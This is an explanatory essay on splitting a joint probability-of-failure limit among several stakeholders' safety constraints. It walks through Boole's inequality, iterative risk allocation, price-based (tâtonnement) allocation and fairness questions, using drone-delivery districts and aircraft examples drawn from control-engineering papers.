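# Dividing a shared risk budget among stakeholders' probabilistic safety constraints

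## What a shared risk budget is and whom it concerns

A shared risk budget is a single upper limit on the probability that an automated system breaks any of several safety requirements. For example, a regulator might require a fleet of delivery drones to keep the probability of a crash in any of several neighbourhoods below 1%. That 1% is the budget, written Δ. The operator can stay within it in many ways, from putting nearly all the risk on one neighbourhood to spreading it across all of them, and the people who live under the flight paths have reason to care about the operator's choice.

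The idea comes from control engineering, the field that designs rules for steering machines. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) proposed that a planner should divide up the permitted probability of failure, and they called this division risk allocation. Their examples were a race car and an underwater survey vehicle, each with one operator who both gains from the speed and suffers the crash. With several stakeholders (people or groups whose interests the requirements protect, or who act under the common limit), one may gain from the speed while another suffers the crash.

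### Why the limit is not zero

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small automated passenger aircraft flying from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, past a no-fly zone and a storm. The shortest route passes so close to both that a slight gust can push the aircraft into one of them. A wider safety margin lowers that risk but lengthens the trip, and it can't remove the risk entirely because there is usually a small chance of a disturbance larger than the margin. The passengers therefore have to accept some risk, and it makes sense to let them state how much. In this example, they accept at most a 1% chance of missing the itinerary, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone.

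Instead of limiting the probability of failure, a planner could assign failure a penalty and weigh it against fuel and time. Ono and Williams object that the penalty would often be arbitrary. Their underwater vehicle maps the seafloor, and nobody can say with confidence what a scientific discovery is worth compared with a lost vehicle. Ono and colleagues add that even a very large penalty does not guarantee any particular bound on the probability of failure. Both points are fair, but someone still has to choose a bound of 1% rather than 0.1%, and that choice also trades safety against fuel and time.

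### Limits on one requirement and limits on all of them

A *policy* is the rule by which an automated system chooses its actions. Based on what the system has observed and done so far, the policy gives the next action or a probability for each possible action. A *constraint* is a condition that the outcome must satisfy, such as "no drone comes down in district A". A *chance constraint* is a constraint that the system may violate with at most a small, stated probability.

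Where there are several constraints, a probability limit can apply to each one or to all of them together:

- An *individual chance constraint* limits the probability of violating one given constraint: Pr[constraint i fails] ≤ δ_i.
- A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability of violating at least one of them: Pr[any constraint fails] ≤ Δ.

Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, use a race car to explain the difference between individual and joint chance constraints. Individual constraints limit the probability that the car hits a wall at each instant, while a joint constraint limits the probability that it hits a wall anywhere between start and goal. Suppose a race has 100 instants and the car has a 0.1% chance of crashing at each, independently of the others. The chance of a crash somewhere in the race is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

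Operators usually care about the whole race. The owner of an underwater vehicle wants to limit the probability of losing it during a mission, which can last 20 hours, and has little interest in the probability of losing it in any given second. Unfortunately the joint limit is also much the harder of the two to compute with. Engineers get round this by replacing it with a set of individual limits, or *shares*, that add up to no more than Δ. (Boole's inequality guarantees that this is safe, and an algorithm called iterative risk allocation searches for shares that make the plan cheap.)

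The shares need not be equal, and in the race car example they should not be. Ono and Williams set a risk limit of 0.1% for the whole race and compare two drivers. The first leaves the same margin from the walls everywhere. The second leaves a thin margin at the corner, where cutting in makes the path much shorter, and a wide one on the straight, where driving close to the wall barely shortens it. The second driver finishes sooner under the same limit.

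Nobody has a complaint about this, since the same driver bears the risk at the corner and on the straight. If each stretch of wall belongs to a different household, the joint constraint still holds, because it doesn't restrict which wall the car hits. But the household at the corner bears most of the risk, because taking risk there saves the most time.

### How the question arises for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should carry quantitative guarantees, since testing alone can miss serious failures. A guaranteed safe system has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces the guarantee. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy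 and world model, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. A joint chance constraint fits this form, with the probability that at least one requirement fails as the number and all values up to Δ as the permissible set. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a set of specifications in place of a single one, because an adequate specification is hard to write. This also suits a case in which a hospital, a power company and a city council each supply a requirement. They hold that the risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation, but their definition contains no rule for dividing one permitted probability among the parties.

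Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and there are 100 steps, this bound is about 99%, so model errors alone could use up a 1% risk budget. Existing methods also fall well short of the proposal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking the plans of agents built on language models, finds no approach that is sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and useful all at once. Translating ordinary language into formal requirements is a particular weakness, because the output is usually well formed but often means the wrong thing. Narrower versions look more tractable.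 *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the approach to agents that act through software tools, and requires a proof to pass a check before a requested operation runs.

### Three districts under one limit

Delivery drones are a convenient example because they have already crashed on people's property. On 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, Michigan, then hit a fibre-optic line as it climbed and lost a propeller. 7 News Detroit's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage* identifies the customer as Jim Brennan and the owner of the damaged garage as his neighbour, Logan Coomes. Nobody was hurt. Brennan says his home is now on a no-drones list, which is a blunt safety constraint that bans all flights at one address. In February of that year another Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, according to FOX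 Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*.

In this invented example, a policy routes delivery drones over three districts, A, B and C. Each district requires that no drone come down in it during a stated period, and the chance that at least one district's requirement fails must stay below Δ = 1%. The length of the period greatly affects how safe each flight must be. Amazon makes nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day, according to 7 News Detroit's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. If a fleet of that size had to stay below 1% each day, and every flight carried the same risk, each flight's failure probability would have to be below about one in 600,000.

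Write δ_A, δ_B and δ_C for the shares of the three districts, which may add up to at most 1%. Keeping a district's risk down to its share costs money, because drones have to take detours, fly more slowly or turn down deliveries. The example sets this cost at

cost_i = c_i · ln(1/δ_i), with c = (8, 1, 1).

District A has the large coefficient because it is the hardest to avoid, as a district next to the depot might be. The unit of cost is arbitrary.

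| District | c_i | Cost of holding risk to 1% | Cost of holding risk to 0.1% | Cost of each further halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 36.8 | 55.3 | 5.5 |
| B | 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

This formula is stylised, and its main virtue is that anyone can check the results with a pocket calculator. Still, it has the right general shape. The cost grows without limit as the share approaches zero, which matches the earlier point that no margin removes all risk. For a standard class of problems (linear dynamics, bell-curve disturbances, a convex cost and a budget of at most 50%), Ono and Williams prove that a larger share never raises the cost of the best plan, and that each further increase in a share reduces the cost by no more than the one before. The logarithm has both properties. The formula leaves out any interaction between districts. On a real map, a detour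 around A may well pass over B, and then the cost of protecting B depends on how strictly the operator protects A.

Even so, the example is enough to show that the division matters. If each district gets a third of a percent, the total cost is 10 · ln 300, or 57.0. If A gets 0.5% while B and C get 0.25% each, the total falls to 54.4. The limit of 1% holds in both cases. (The second division is not yet the cheapest, which leans further in the same direction.)

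### A share can be a burden or a benefit

Is it good for A to get the larger share? That depends entirely on who A is.

If A, B and C are districts, each one's share is the risk its residents may be exposed to. Moving from equal thirds to the second division raises the permitted chance of a drone coming down in A from 0.33% to 0.5%, while B and C become safer. The saving of 2.7 goes to the drone company and perhaps to its customers, who may not live in A. The people of A therefore have the most reason to object, if anyone does.

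The same numbers can describe three drone operators, A, B and C, under one common limit, where δ_A is the probability that operator A's fleet has an accident. A share is now *permission* to take risk, so a larger one lets operator A fly shorter routes, which lowers its cost by 3.2. Operators B and C have to fly more carefully, which raises each one's cost by about 0.3. This time A benefits, and any complaint will come from B and C. The residents on the ground still face a total risk of up to 1%, but the calculation no longer includes them.

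Research on fleets with several vehicles mostly treats a share of the risk budget as permission to take risk. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, Ono and Williams (2009) imagine two unmanned aircraft fighting a forest fire, a water tanker and a reconnaissance vehicle, with a limit of 0.1% on the chance of losing either. Both work better at low altitude, where the risk is greater, but the tanker gains more from flying low. The best plan therefore gives the tanker most of the risk and keeps the other aircraft high. Ono and Williams then treat risk as a commodity that each aircraft buys, which makes sense when every buyer wants more of it, whereas a district exposed to the risk would pay to have less. In the forest fire example, the loss of either aircraft also ends the same mission, so there is no separate victim to consider. In city airspace, by contrast, drones have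 different operators with different priorities, and *FairFly* (2020) notes that a plan can be unfair among them. Its example is two missions with the same ten-minute deadline, one of which gets a one-minute path and the other a nine-minute path.

Some people both benefit from the deliveries and bear their risk. Brennan got the shampoo as well as the risk of a drone in his garden, whereas Coomes, on that afternoon, had only the risk. A district full of regular customers might accept a larger share of the risk in return for cheaper deliveries, but a district that never orders anything has no such reason to accept it. The two meanings of "share" are easy to confuse because the formulas are identical. It may be reasonable to argue that an operator deserves a larger share because it can put the risk to better use, but applying the same argument to districts would put the most danger over whichever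 people are the most expensive to protect.

Setting a 1% limit for the three districts therefore leaves several questions open. How can the total be divided so that the guarantee still holds? Is the cheapest division fair to the people it exposes to risk, and if not, what would a fairer one cost? Who is entitled to decide, given that the drone company gets the savings while its drones fly over the districts?

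## How one joint tolerance is divided into separate shares

The drone operator has to show that the chance of an accident in at least one of the districts A, B and C stays below 1%. To calculate that probability exactly, the operator would need to know how accidents in different districts are related, such as whether a storm that brings down a drone over A also brings one down over B. Dividing the budget into shares avoids this requirement, because elementary probability gives an upper bound on the joint risk that holds however the accidents are related.

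### Adding up separate limits

Write F_A, F_B and F_C for the events that each district's requirement fails. Boole's inequality is then

Pr[F_A or F_B or F_C] ≤ Pr[F_A] + Pr[F_B] + Pr[F_C].

To see why, imagine a very large number of periods, and count those with an accident in A, those with an accident in B and those with an accident in C. Every period with any accident enters the sum of the three counts at least once. A period with accidents in two districts enters it twice. So the sum can be too high, but never too low. If the operator holds each district's risk to its share, and the shares add up to no more than Δ, it follows that

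Pr[any requirement fails] ≤ δ_A + δ_B + δ_C ≤ Δ,

which is the joint limit.

For a detailed plan, Ono and Williams divide the tolerance much more finely. They give each constraint a share at each time step, so a plan with N constraints and T time steps has N × T shares. A district's share is the sum of the shares for its constraints across all time steps.

Conveniently, nobody has to examine the districts together. Three engineers could check the three requirements with three different methods and add their results, which would also suit the hospital, the power company and the city council in the earlier example. But they must all check the same policy. If the operator reroutes drones around A after the engineer for B has finished, the detour may pass over B, and the figure for B is then out of date. If each result is a statistical estimate with a 5% chance of being wrong, Boole's inequality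 also applies to those errors, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong may be as high as 15%.

### How far the sum overstates the risk

Suppose each district gets a third of the budget, 0.333%, and the operator uses each share in full. The shares add up to 1%, but the joint risk depends on how often the accidents coincide.

| How accidents in the three districts are related | True joint risk |
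|---|---|
| Never in the same period | 1% |
| Independent | 0.997% |
| Half of each district's risk comes from one common cause | about 0.67% |
| Always together | 0.333% |

The figure for independent accidents is 1 − (1 − 1/300)³, which is very close to 1% because two independent accidents, each with a chance of one in 300, coincide only about once in 90,000 periods. The operator therefore loses almost nothing by using the bound when accidents are independent. The bound becomes loose only when accidents tend to happen together (statisticians call this positive dependence), and it gets looser as that tendency grows. In general, the joint risk lies between the largest individual risk and the sum of the individual risks.

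Engineers call a method *conservative* when it keeps the system safer than the limit requires, usually as a criticism. For example, if accidents always struck all three districts together, the operator could let the risk in each one rise to 1% and still meet the joint limit. Under the example's cost formula, the total cost would fall from 57.0 to 46.1, but the risk to every household would triple. The slack in Boole's inequality is therefore wasteful for the operator but gives residents unintended extra protection.

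The crash risks at different instants along a single vehicle's path are often positively dependent. A race car that is half a metre off its line at one instant will probably still be off it a moment later, so the crash probabilities at neighbouring instants largely cover the same crashes. Adding up these probabilities over a hundred instants can overstate the risk considerably.

### Checking the joint event directly

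The joint probability is hard to calculate directly. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021) point out in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* that evaluating a joint chance constraint for even one plan requires integrating over multiple variables at once, which is generally feasible only when there are few of them. A planner would have to repeat that calculation for every plan it considers.

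Simulation is the usual substitute. The operator runs the plan many times with random disturbances and counts the runs in which anything goes wrong. At a limit of 1%, 10,000 runs of a plan that just meets the limit will produce about 100 failures, and the estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. The aircraft passengers' limit of 0.0001% for entering the storm or the no-fly zone requires far more runs. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the operator would need about three million runs without a single failure. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) describes the same problem with planners that rely on samples. The number of samples they need grows without bound as the required safety approaches certainty, and even then the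 guarantee holds only with some probability.

Li and colleagues avoid both the integral and the sampling. Their method applies when the disturbance follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and adds to the planned outcome. It rewrites the disturbance as a set of independent components and gives each one an allowed range, chosen so that every constraint holds as long as all the components stay in range. Because the components are independent, the probability that they all stay in range is the product of their individual probabilities, and the method doesn't need Boole's inequality across the constraints. In two control examples, they find this less conservative than dividing the budget by constraint. It probably helps most when many constraints depend on only a few sources of disturbance.

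However, this method gives stakeholders such as district A no share of their own, because it divides the budget among components of the noise, such as a crosswind. A direct check of the joint event can establish that the total risk is below 1%, but it also sets no limit for any one district. Each district still bears some risk, which nobody has chosen. The operator can find out what that risk is by counting the simulated accidents in each district, and could publish the result. With explicit shares, somebody decides the division in advance and others can dispute it.

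### From a share to a safety margin

A share is a probability, but a planner needs to know where the drone may fly. Suppose that a drone passes beside the boundary of a district, and that gusts push it sideways by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 10 metres. The operator can't control the gusts, but can choose how far from the boundary to aim. The required distance is

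margin = σ · z(δ),

where z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds, on one given side, with probability δ.

| Share δ | z(δ), in standard deviations | Margin if σ is 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 23 m |
| 0.5% | 2.58 | 26 m |
| 0.333% | 2.71 | 27 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31 m |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 48 m |

Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% adds less than 8 metres. In open country the extra distance may make almost no difference, but there may be no room for it in a narrow corridor between two districts.

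Once every share has become a margin, the problem no longer contains probabilities. The planner looks for the best path that keeps the required distance from each boundary, which standard software can find quickly. Ben Ayton and Steve Levine explain in 2016 MIT course notes on Ono and Williams' algorithm that this works for linear systems with bell-curve disturbances because the steering commands move the average path but don't change the spread around it. The planner can therefore compute every σ before it starts.

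The margin can be too small if it is computed from inaccurate estimates. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour consider a planner that estimates an obstacle's average position from past measurements and then treats the estimate as exact. They show that this planner has a 50% chance of exceeding its own probability limit, because the estimate is as likely to err on the dangerous side as on the safe one. More measurements reduce the size of the excess but not the chance of it. They therefore widen the margin by a bound on the estimation error, so that the limit holds with a stated confidence.

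### Equal shares as a default

The simplest method is to make all the shares equal. According to Ono and colleagues, two groups of researchers did this in 2006. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour still describe the approach as simple but generally conservative.

Most constraints don't limit the plan at any given moment, so part of their share goes unused. For example, a plan might have four constraints with a share of 1% each. If the best path runs 3.09 standard deviations from one of the boundaries, the true risk there is 0.1%, and the other 0.9% of that share is unused. Engineers call such a constraint *inactive*. Another boundary may block a shortcut, so that the best path keeps exactly 2.33 standard deviations from it, the minimum a 1% share allows. This constraint is *active*, and giving it the unused risk from the others would let the path run closer to the boundary.

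The size of an equal share also depends on how an engineer writes the requirements. Planners often describe an obstacle by its flat sides. If each side of a square no-fly zone gets a share at every time step, a plan with ten steps and three such zones has 120 shares, and a budget of 1% leaves 0.0083% for each. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour point out that this is needlessly strict, because a vehicle is outside a square if it is on the outer side of any one of the four edges. One share per zone and time step is therefore enough. Each share then rises fourfold, to 0.033%, and the margin falls from 3.76 to 3.40 standard deviations without further optimisation.

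When zones belong to different people, giving every written constraint an equal share of the risk can divide it unequally among them. A district whose requirement takes four constraints is allotted four times as much risk as a district whose requirement takes one. An equal split among constraints therefore doesn't show whether an equal split among districts would be fair.

### Iterative risk allocation

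Ono and Williams' algorithm, *iterative risk allocation* (IRA), starts from equal shares and moves the idle risk to where the plan can use it. It goes through these steps:

1. Give every constraint the same share.
2. Turn the shares into margins and find the cheapest plan that keeps them.
3. Calculate the true risk p_i of each constraint under that plan. If p_i is below the share, the constraint is inactive. If it equals the share (within a small tolerance), the constraint is active.
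4. Reduce the share of each inactive constraint to α · δ_i + (1 − α) · p_i, where α is a number between 0 and 1. This puts the new share somewhere between the old share and the true risk.
5. Add up all the shares, subtract the sum from Δ, and divide what is left equally among the active constraints.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost hardly changes any more, or when all or none of the constraints are active.

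(The algorithm as printed in the 2008 paper repeats the loop while the change in cost is *smaller* than the tolerance, which looks like a slip. Ayton and Levine have it the other way round.)

As an example of one round, suppose a budget of 0.04 is split equally among four constraints, so each begins with 0.01. The planner finds the shortest path under these shares. Three constraints are inactive, with a true risk of 0.001 each, and the fourth is active. With α = 0.5, each inactive share falls to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0055. The four shares then add up to 3 × 0.0055 + 0.01 = 0.0265, which leaves 0.0135 of the budget. This goes to the active constraint, raising its share to 0.0235. Its margin shrinks from 2.33 to 1.99 standard deviations, so the planner can look for a shorter path.

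If the true risk of the other three stayed at 0.001, the next rounds would go as follows.

| | Each inactive share | Active share | Margin at the active constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 2.33 |
| After round 1 | 0.0055 | 0.0235 | 1.99 |
| After round 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0303 | 1.88 |
| After round 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0336 | 1.83 |
| In the limit | 0.0010 | 0.0370 | 1.79 |

The true risks change as the path moves, and an inactive constraint may become active. This is one reason to take back only part of the idle risk in each round. In their tests, Ono and Williams began with α = 0.7 and reduced it by 2% per round, which was as fast as they could go without making the algorithm unstable.

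By the end of this example, the algorithm has assigned 0.037 of the 0.04 risk budget, or more than 90%, to the active constraint. It uses no information about who would be affected if that constraint were violated.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The joint limit holds after every round because the shares never add up to more than Δ. An operator who runs out of time can therefore use the latest plan.

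The cost also never rises from one round to the next. When the algorithm tightens the inactive constraints, the current plan still satisfies all the constraints, because each new share remains above the true risk. The plan was already the best under looser limits, so it is still the best. When the algorithm then loosens the active constraints, new plans become possible and none are ruled out, so the best plan can't get worse. Ono and Williams show that the cost strictly falls if it is linear in the steering commands.

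The diminishing savings from larger shares are part of a more general result. With a convex cost and a budget of at most 50%, the lowest achievable cost is a convex function of all the shares together, so a division that no small change can improve has the lowest cost overall. The proof compares the best plans for two divisions of the budget with the plan halfway between them. If one division gives a constraint a share of 1% and the other gives it 0.1%, the halfway plan keeps at least the average of the two margins, which is 2.71 standard deviations. The halfway share of 0.55% requires only 2.54, so the halfway plan is allowed. Because the cost is convex, this plan costs no more than the average of the two.

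None of this ensures that IRA finds the optimal division. The algorithm only moves risk from inactive constraints to active ones, so it has no risk left to move once every constraint is active. Ono and Williams state that reaching this point does not mean the division is optimal. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) cites their paper for the opposite claim, that a solution is optimal once all constraints are active, but this appears to be a mistake.

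In the three-district example, more risk always saves money, so the operator uses every share in full. All three constraints are therefore active from the start, and IRA stops at equal thirds, although a division that favours A is cheaper. To find that improvement, a planner has to do something IRA does not, which is to compare how much the total cost would fall if each active constraint had slightly more risk (the price of risk).

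The subgradient method, one of those available in 2008 for dividing a joint tolerance, estimates how the cost responds to each share and adjusts all the shares accordingly. With suitably shrinking steps, it is certain to approach the optimum eventually, but it is slow, so Ono and Williams looked for another method.

### How well it worked in tests

Ono and Williams tried IRA on 237 randomly generated problems. In each, a controller had to keep a moving object between an upper and a lower limit for ten time steps, with as little control effort as possible and a risk budget of 5%. Two limits over ten steps make 20 constraints, each with an initial share of 0.25%. They compared IRA with two older methods on the same problems. *Ellipsoidal relaxation* constructs a region that contains the uncertain path with 95% probability and requires the whole region to stay within the limits. *Particle control*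 draws random samples of the disturbance and optimises the plan against those samples.

| Method | Average cost | Computing time | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 3.78% |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | below 0.001% |
| Particle control | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 2.81% |

Ellipsoidal relaxation was the fastest, but it used almost none of the permitted risk, so the objective value it was minimizing came out almost four times as high. Particle control reached an objective value close to IRA's but took more than 600 times as long. These timings are now old, and the problems were tiny. The failure rates come from 10,000 simulated runs, so they measure joint failure directly. IRA's plans failed in 3.78% of runs, although 5% was allowed. Part of the gap must be the overlap between failures at neighbouring time steps, which Boole's inequality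 counts more than once, and the rest is risk that stayed allocated to inactive constraints.

The missing guarantee did little harm here. After 300 rounds and about 26 seconds, the version of the subgradient method that is guaranteed to converge eventually had an average cost of 0.0978, worse than IRA's. IRA did worse than the subgradient methods on several problems, always by less than 0.01. That difference isn't negligible next to an average cost of 0.09, but the subgradient methods sometimes did worse than IRA by as much as 0.08.

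This comparison leaves out a plan with fixed equal shares, the most obvious alternative. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras include one in their simulation, where a 300 kg spacecraft approaches another in orbit over 15 time steps and has to stay inside its line of sight, with a risk budget of 3%. The true probability of leaving that region at any point was 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998% with IRA. The spacecraft spends most of the approach near two sides of the region, so IRA shifted risk to those sides from the other two.

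That second figure is suspiciously good, because it would mean that violations at different steps almost never coincide, even though a position error tends to carry over from one step to the next. It may be closer to a sum of the individual risks than to the probability of the joint event. Even if both figures are accurate, the risk more than doubled, and Pilipovsky and Tsiotras report only a slight decrease in cost in return. They consider it an advantage that the true risk is now so close to the design limit, which may be reasonable for a mission whose owner has accepted 3%. The trade would be hard to defend if the risk fell on somebody else.

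### Obstacles, feedback and replanning

The convexity result no longer holds when, for example, there is an obstacle in the middle of the map. A drone can pass a tower on the left or on the right, but the path halfway between those two goes through the tower. Ono and colleagues handle this with branch and bound, a method that splits the problem into convex cases, such as "pass on the left", and discards those that can't beat the best plan found so far. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of obstacles and time steps.

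Feedback causes a different difficulty, because the spread σ is no longer a fixed number. A policy that corrects its course after each gust reduces σ by an amount that depends on how strongly it corrects. The margin σ · z(δ) is then a product of two unknowns, one of which depends on the policy and the other on the share, and the averaging argument no longer works. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour note a similar difficulty in their setting, where choosing the path and the shares together also makes the problem non-convex.

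Pilipovsky and Tsiotras optimise the feedback as well as the shares, alternating between finding the best policy for the current shares and improving the shares for that policy. Each round still can't make the objective worse. They also adopt the 2008 convexity result, but its proof assumed that the controls can't affect the spread. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, object that this alternation isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum, because each stage holds the other stage's variables fixed.

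Their own method prepares a set of feedback rules in advance (125 in their example) and, while the vehicle is moving, repeatedly chooses one of them together with a new division of the risk. Limiting the choice to this set and using a slightly cautious approximation of z(δ) lets standard solvers handle the problem again. In a simulated journey around one obstacle, the fastest version averaged 0.35 seconds per decision, whereas solving the problem separately for every rule took 224 seconds. However, the simulated vehicle moves in time steps of 0.1, so if the unit is seconds, even the fastest version is too slow to run in real time.

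Barbosa and Löfberg also include the shares in the objective the planner minimizes. This penalizes risk, so the planner may leave some of the budget unused, unlike the practice of treating the budget as something to be used up. When they raised the weight on risk from 1 to 10, the vehicle took a longer route and kept further from the obstacle.

Replanning also changes what the total covers. In this example, each plan looks ten steps ahead and has a risk budget of 15%. At the next step the vehicle makes a new plan, again with a budget of 15%. The limit therefore applies to each plan separately, and the risk over the whole journey can be higher. A resident promised a 1% limit per month would want the operator to deduct the risk already taken before making the next plan.

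## Pricing risk when several parties draw on one budget

A price-based method finds the split with the lowest total cost by comparing how much a little extra risk is worth to each party. Iterative risk allocation does not make this comparison. Suppose again that A, B and C are drone operators, now sharing a city's 1% risk limit, so each wants a larger share.

### Where the total cost is lowest

An equal three-way split allows each operator an accident probability of 0.333%. If the city moves 0.01 percentage points from B to A, A's cost falls by about 0.24 and B's rises by about 0.03. The total cost falls by about 0.21, and the 1% limit still holds.

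Such a move pays whenever one operator would save more from a little extra risk than another would lose by giving it up. The total cost is therefore lowest when one more unit of risk would save every operator the same amount. That common saving is the *price of risk*, p. (In the language of optimisation, it is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget.)

With the cost formula c_i · ln(1/δ_i), a small increase in the share saves c_i/δ_i per unit of risk. At equal thirds that is 2,400 for A and 300 for B and C. Setting the saving equal to p for every operator gives

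δ_i = c_i / p.

This is the amount of risk operator i would choose at a price of p per unit, which economists would call the operator's demand.

| Price p | A's demand | B's demand | C's demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

At a price of 500, the operators want twice as much risk as the city allows, so the price has to rise. At 1,000, they want exactly the 1% allowed. The lowest-cost split is therefore 0.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%, in proportion to the coefficients 8, 1 and 1. Its total cost is 52.4, compared with 57.0 for equal thirds.

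The price also measures how much the city would save by loosening the limit. Raising the budget from 1% to 1.01% would cut the total cost by about 0.1, which is 1,000 times the added probability. A planner with no limit but a penalty of 1,000 for each operator's accident would choose the same three shares. Ono and Williams objected that such penalties are often arbitrary, but the 1% limit also implies a penalty, which the city can calculate only after solving the problem.

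Equal savings guarantee the lowest total cost only where larger shares bring diminishing savings, as they do with convex costs and bell-curve disturbances. If the budget exceeds the total risk everyone would take for free, the price of risk is zero. If the vehicles can't stay within the budget at any price, the problem has no solution.

### Finding the price by trial and error

The city could calculate the split directly if it knew every operator's cost formula, but even the operators rarely have one. An operator usually has planning software that finds a good plan for a given set of conditions. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, present a method that needs nothing more than that, *market-based iterative risk allocation* (MIRA):

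1. A central program announces a price of risk.
2. Each vehicle's planner looks for the plan with the lowest sum of its own cost and p times its own risk, and reports how much risk that plan takes.
3. If the reported amounts add up to more than the budget, the central program raises the price. If they add up to less, it lowers the price.
4. The two sides repeat this until the total matches the budget.

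Economists call this procedure *tâtonnement*, or a Walrasian auction. Every planner faces the same price, so each one stops adding risk when a further unit would save it exactly p. This makes the savings from a further unit equal across planners, as the optimal split requires. Each vehicle also divides its own share among its constraints and time steps, but sends the central program only its demand, not this division.

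The difficult part is deciding how far to move the price. The textbook rule changes it by a fixed multiple of the excess demand. In the running example, with a multiple of 10,000, the price rises slowly from 500 to 600, 667 and 717. With a multiple of 300,000, it goes from 500 to 3,500, then to 1,357, 568 and 2,852, and never settles. A suitable multiple lies in between, but it depends on the demand curves, which the central program doesn't have access to.

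Ono and Williams instead use *Brent's method*, a standard way of finding where a function crosses zero. It keeps one price that is too low and one that is too high, so the right price lies between them. It estimates that price by fitting a line or curve to the total demand at prices already tried, and halves the interval when the estimate isn't good enough. This always works if total demand changes continuously with the price. They suggest that nobody had used it for tâtonnement before because real markets don't adjust prices in such a complicated way, but this doesn't matter for a planner that needs only the solution.

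Ono and Williams compared computing times on problems with random constraints, averaging ten runs for each number of vehicles.

| Vehicles | One central planner | Price with a fixed multiple | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

For eight vehicles, MIRA took 37.5 seconds and the central planner took 318.5. The advantage came from combining prices with Brent's method, since prices with a fixed multiple were slower than central planning at every size. Both price methods' times assume that the vehicles compute in parallel and leave out communication delays. Eight vehicles computing for up to 37.5 seconds each could do almost as much total work as the central planner, so MIRA mainly reduces waiting time. MIRA slows down with more vehicles because every round lasts until the slowest one finishes.

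Williams and Ono (2010), in *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon*, prove that MIRA reaches exactly the same optimum as a central plan, and report that its central part typically uses less than 0.1% of the computing time.

### The tanker and the reconnaissance aircraft

Ono and Williams also simulated their forest fire scenario. Both aircraft start at the same altitude and fly forward at the same constant speed for ten time steps, with the fire below them at steps six and seven. The goal is for each to fly as low as possible over the fire, but the penalty for altitude there is 100 times higher for the water tanker than for the reconnaissance aircraft.

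MIRA allocated 99.2% of the 0.1% risk budget to the tanker and 0.8% to the reconnaissance aircraft. Both aircraft dived before reaching the fire and climbed as fast as they could after passing it. The tanker used 99.9% of its share over the fire, where low flight was useful. The total cost was within 0.01% of the central planner's.

The split is also a useful check on the running example. With coefficients of 100 and 1, the example's formula would give 99.0% and 1.0%, so the logarithm approximates a problem with bell-curve disturbances fairly well, at least in this case. The optimal split can also strongly favour one party, and here it allows the reconnaissance aircraft a risk of only eight in a million.

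### A price that nobody pays

In MIRA the payment p · δ_i is only a term in each planner's calculation. Nobody owns any risk at the start, no money changes hands, and a vehicle that ends up with a small share gets nothing in return. Ono and Williams call this a "computational economy". This arrangement is reasonable for two aircraft with one owner, who benefits from the total saving whichever aircraft produces it.

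Three separate companies would care about the money. The table compares each company's position under the cheapest split with its position if each received an equal third of the risk budget for free.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, as in MIRA | +7.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Each operator owns a third and may sell it at 1,000 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +1.1 | 0 |
| The city owns the budget and sells it at 1,000 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 | +10.0 |

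The flights, the risks and the total saving of 4.6 are the same in all three rows. If the operators start with equal thirds and can trade, A buys 0.47 percentage points from the other two and everyone gains. If the city sells the whole budget, A pays 8 and B and C pay 1 each, so all three would have preferred free equal thirds. The price determines how much risk each operator takes, but someone still has to decide who owns the risk initially.

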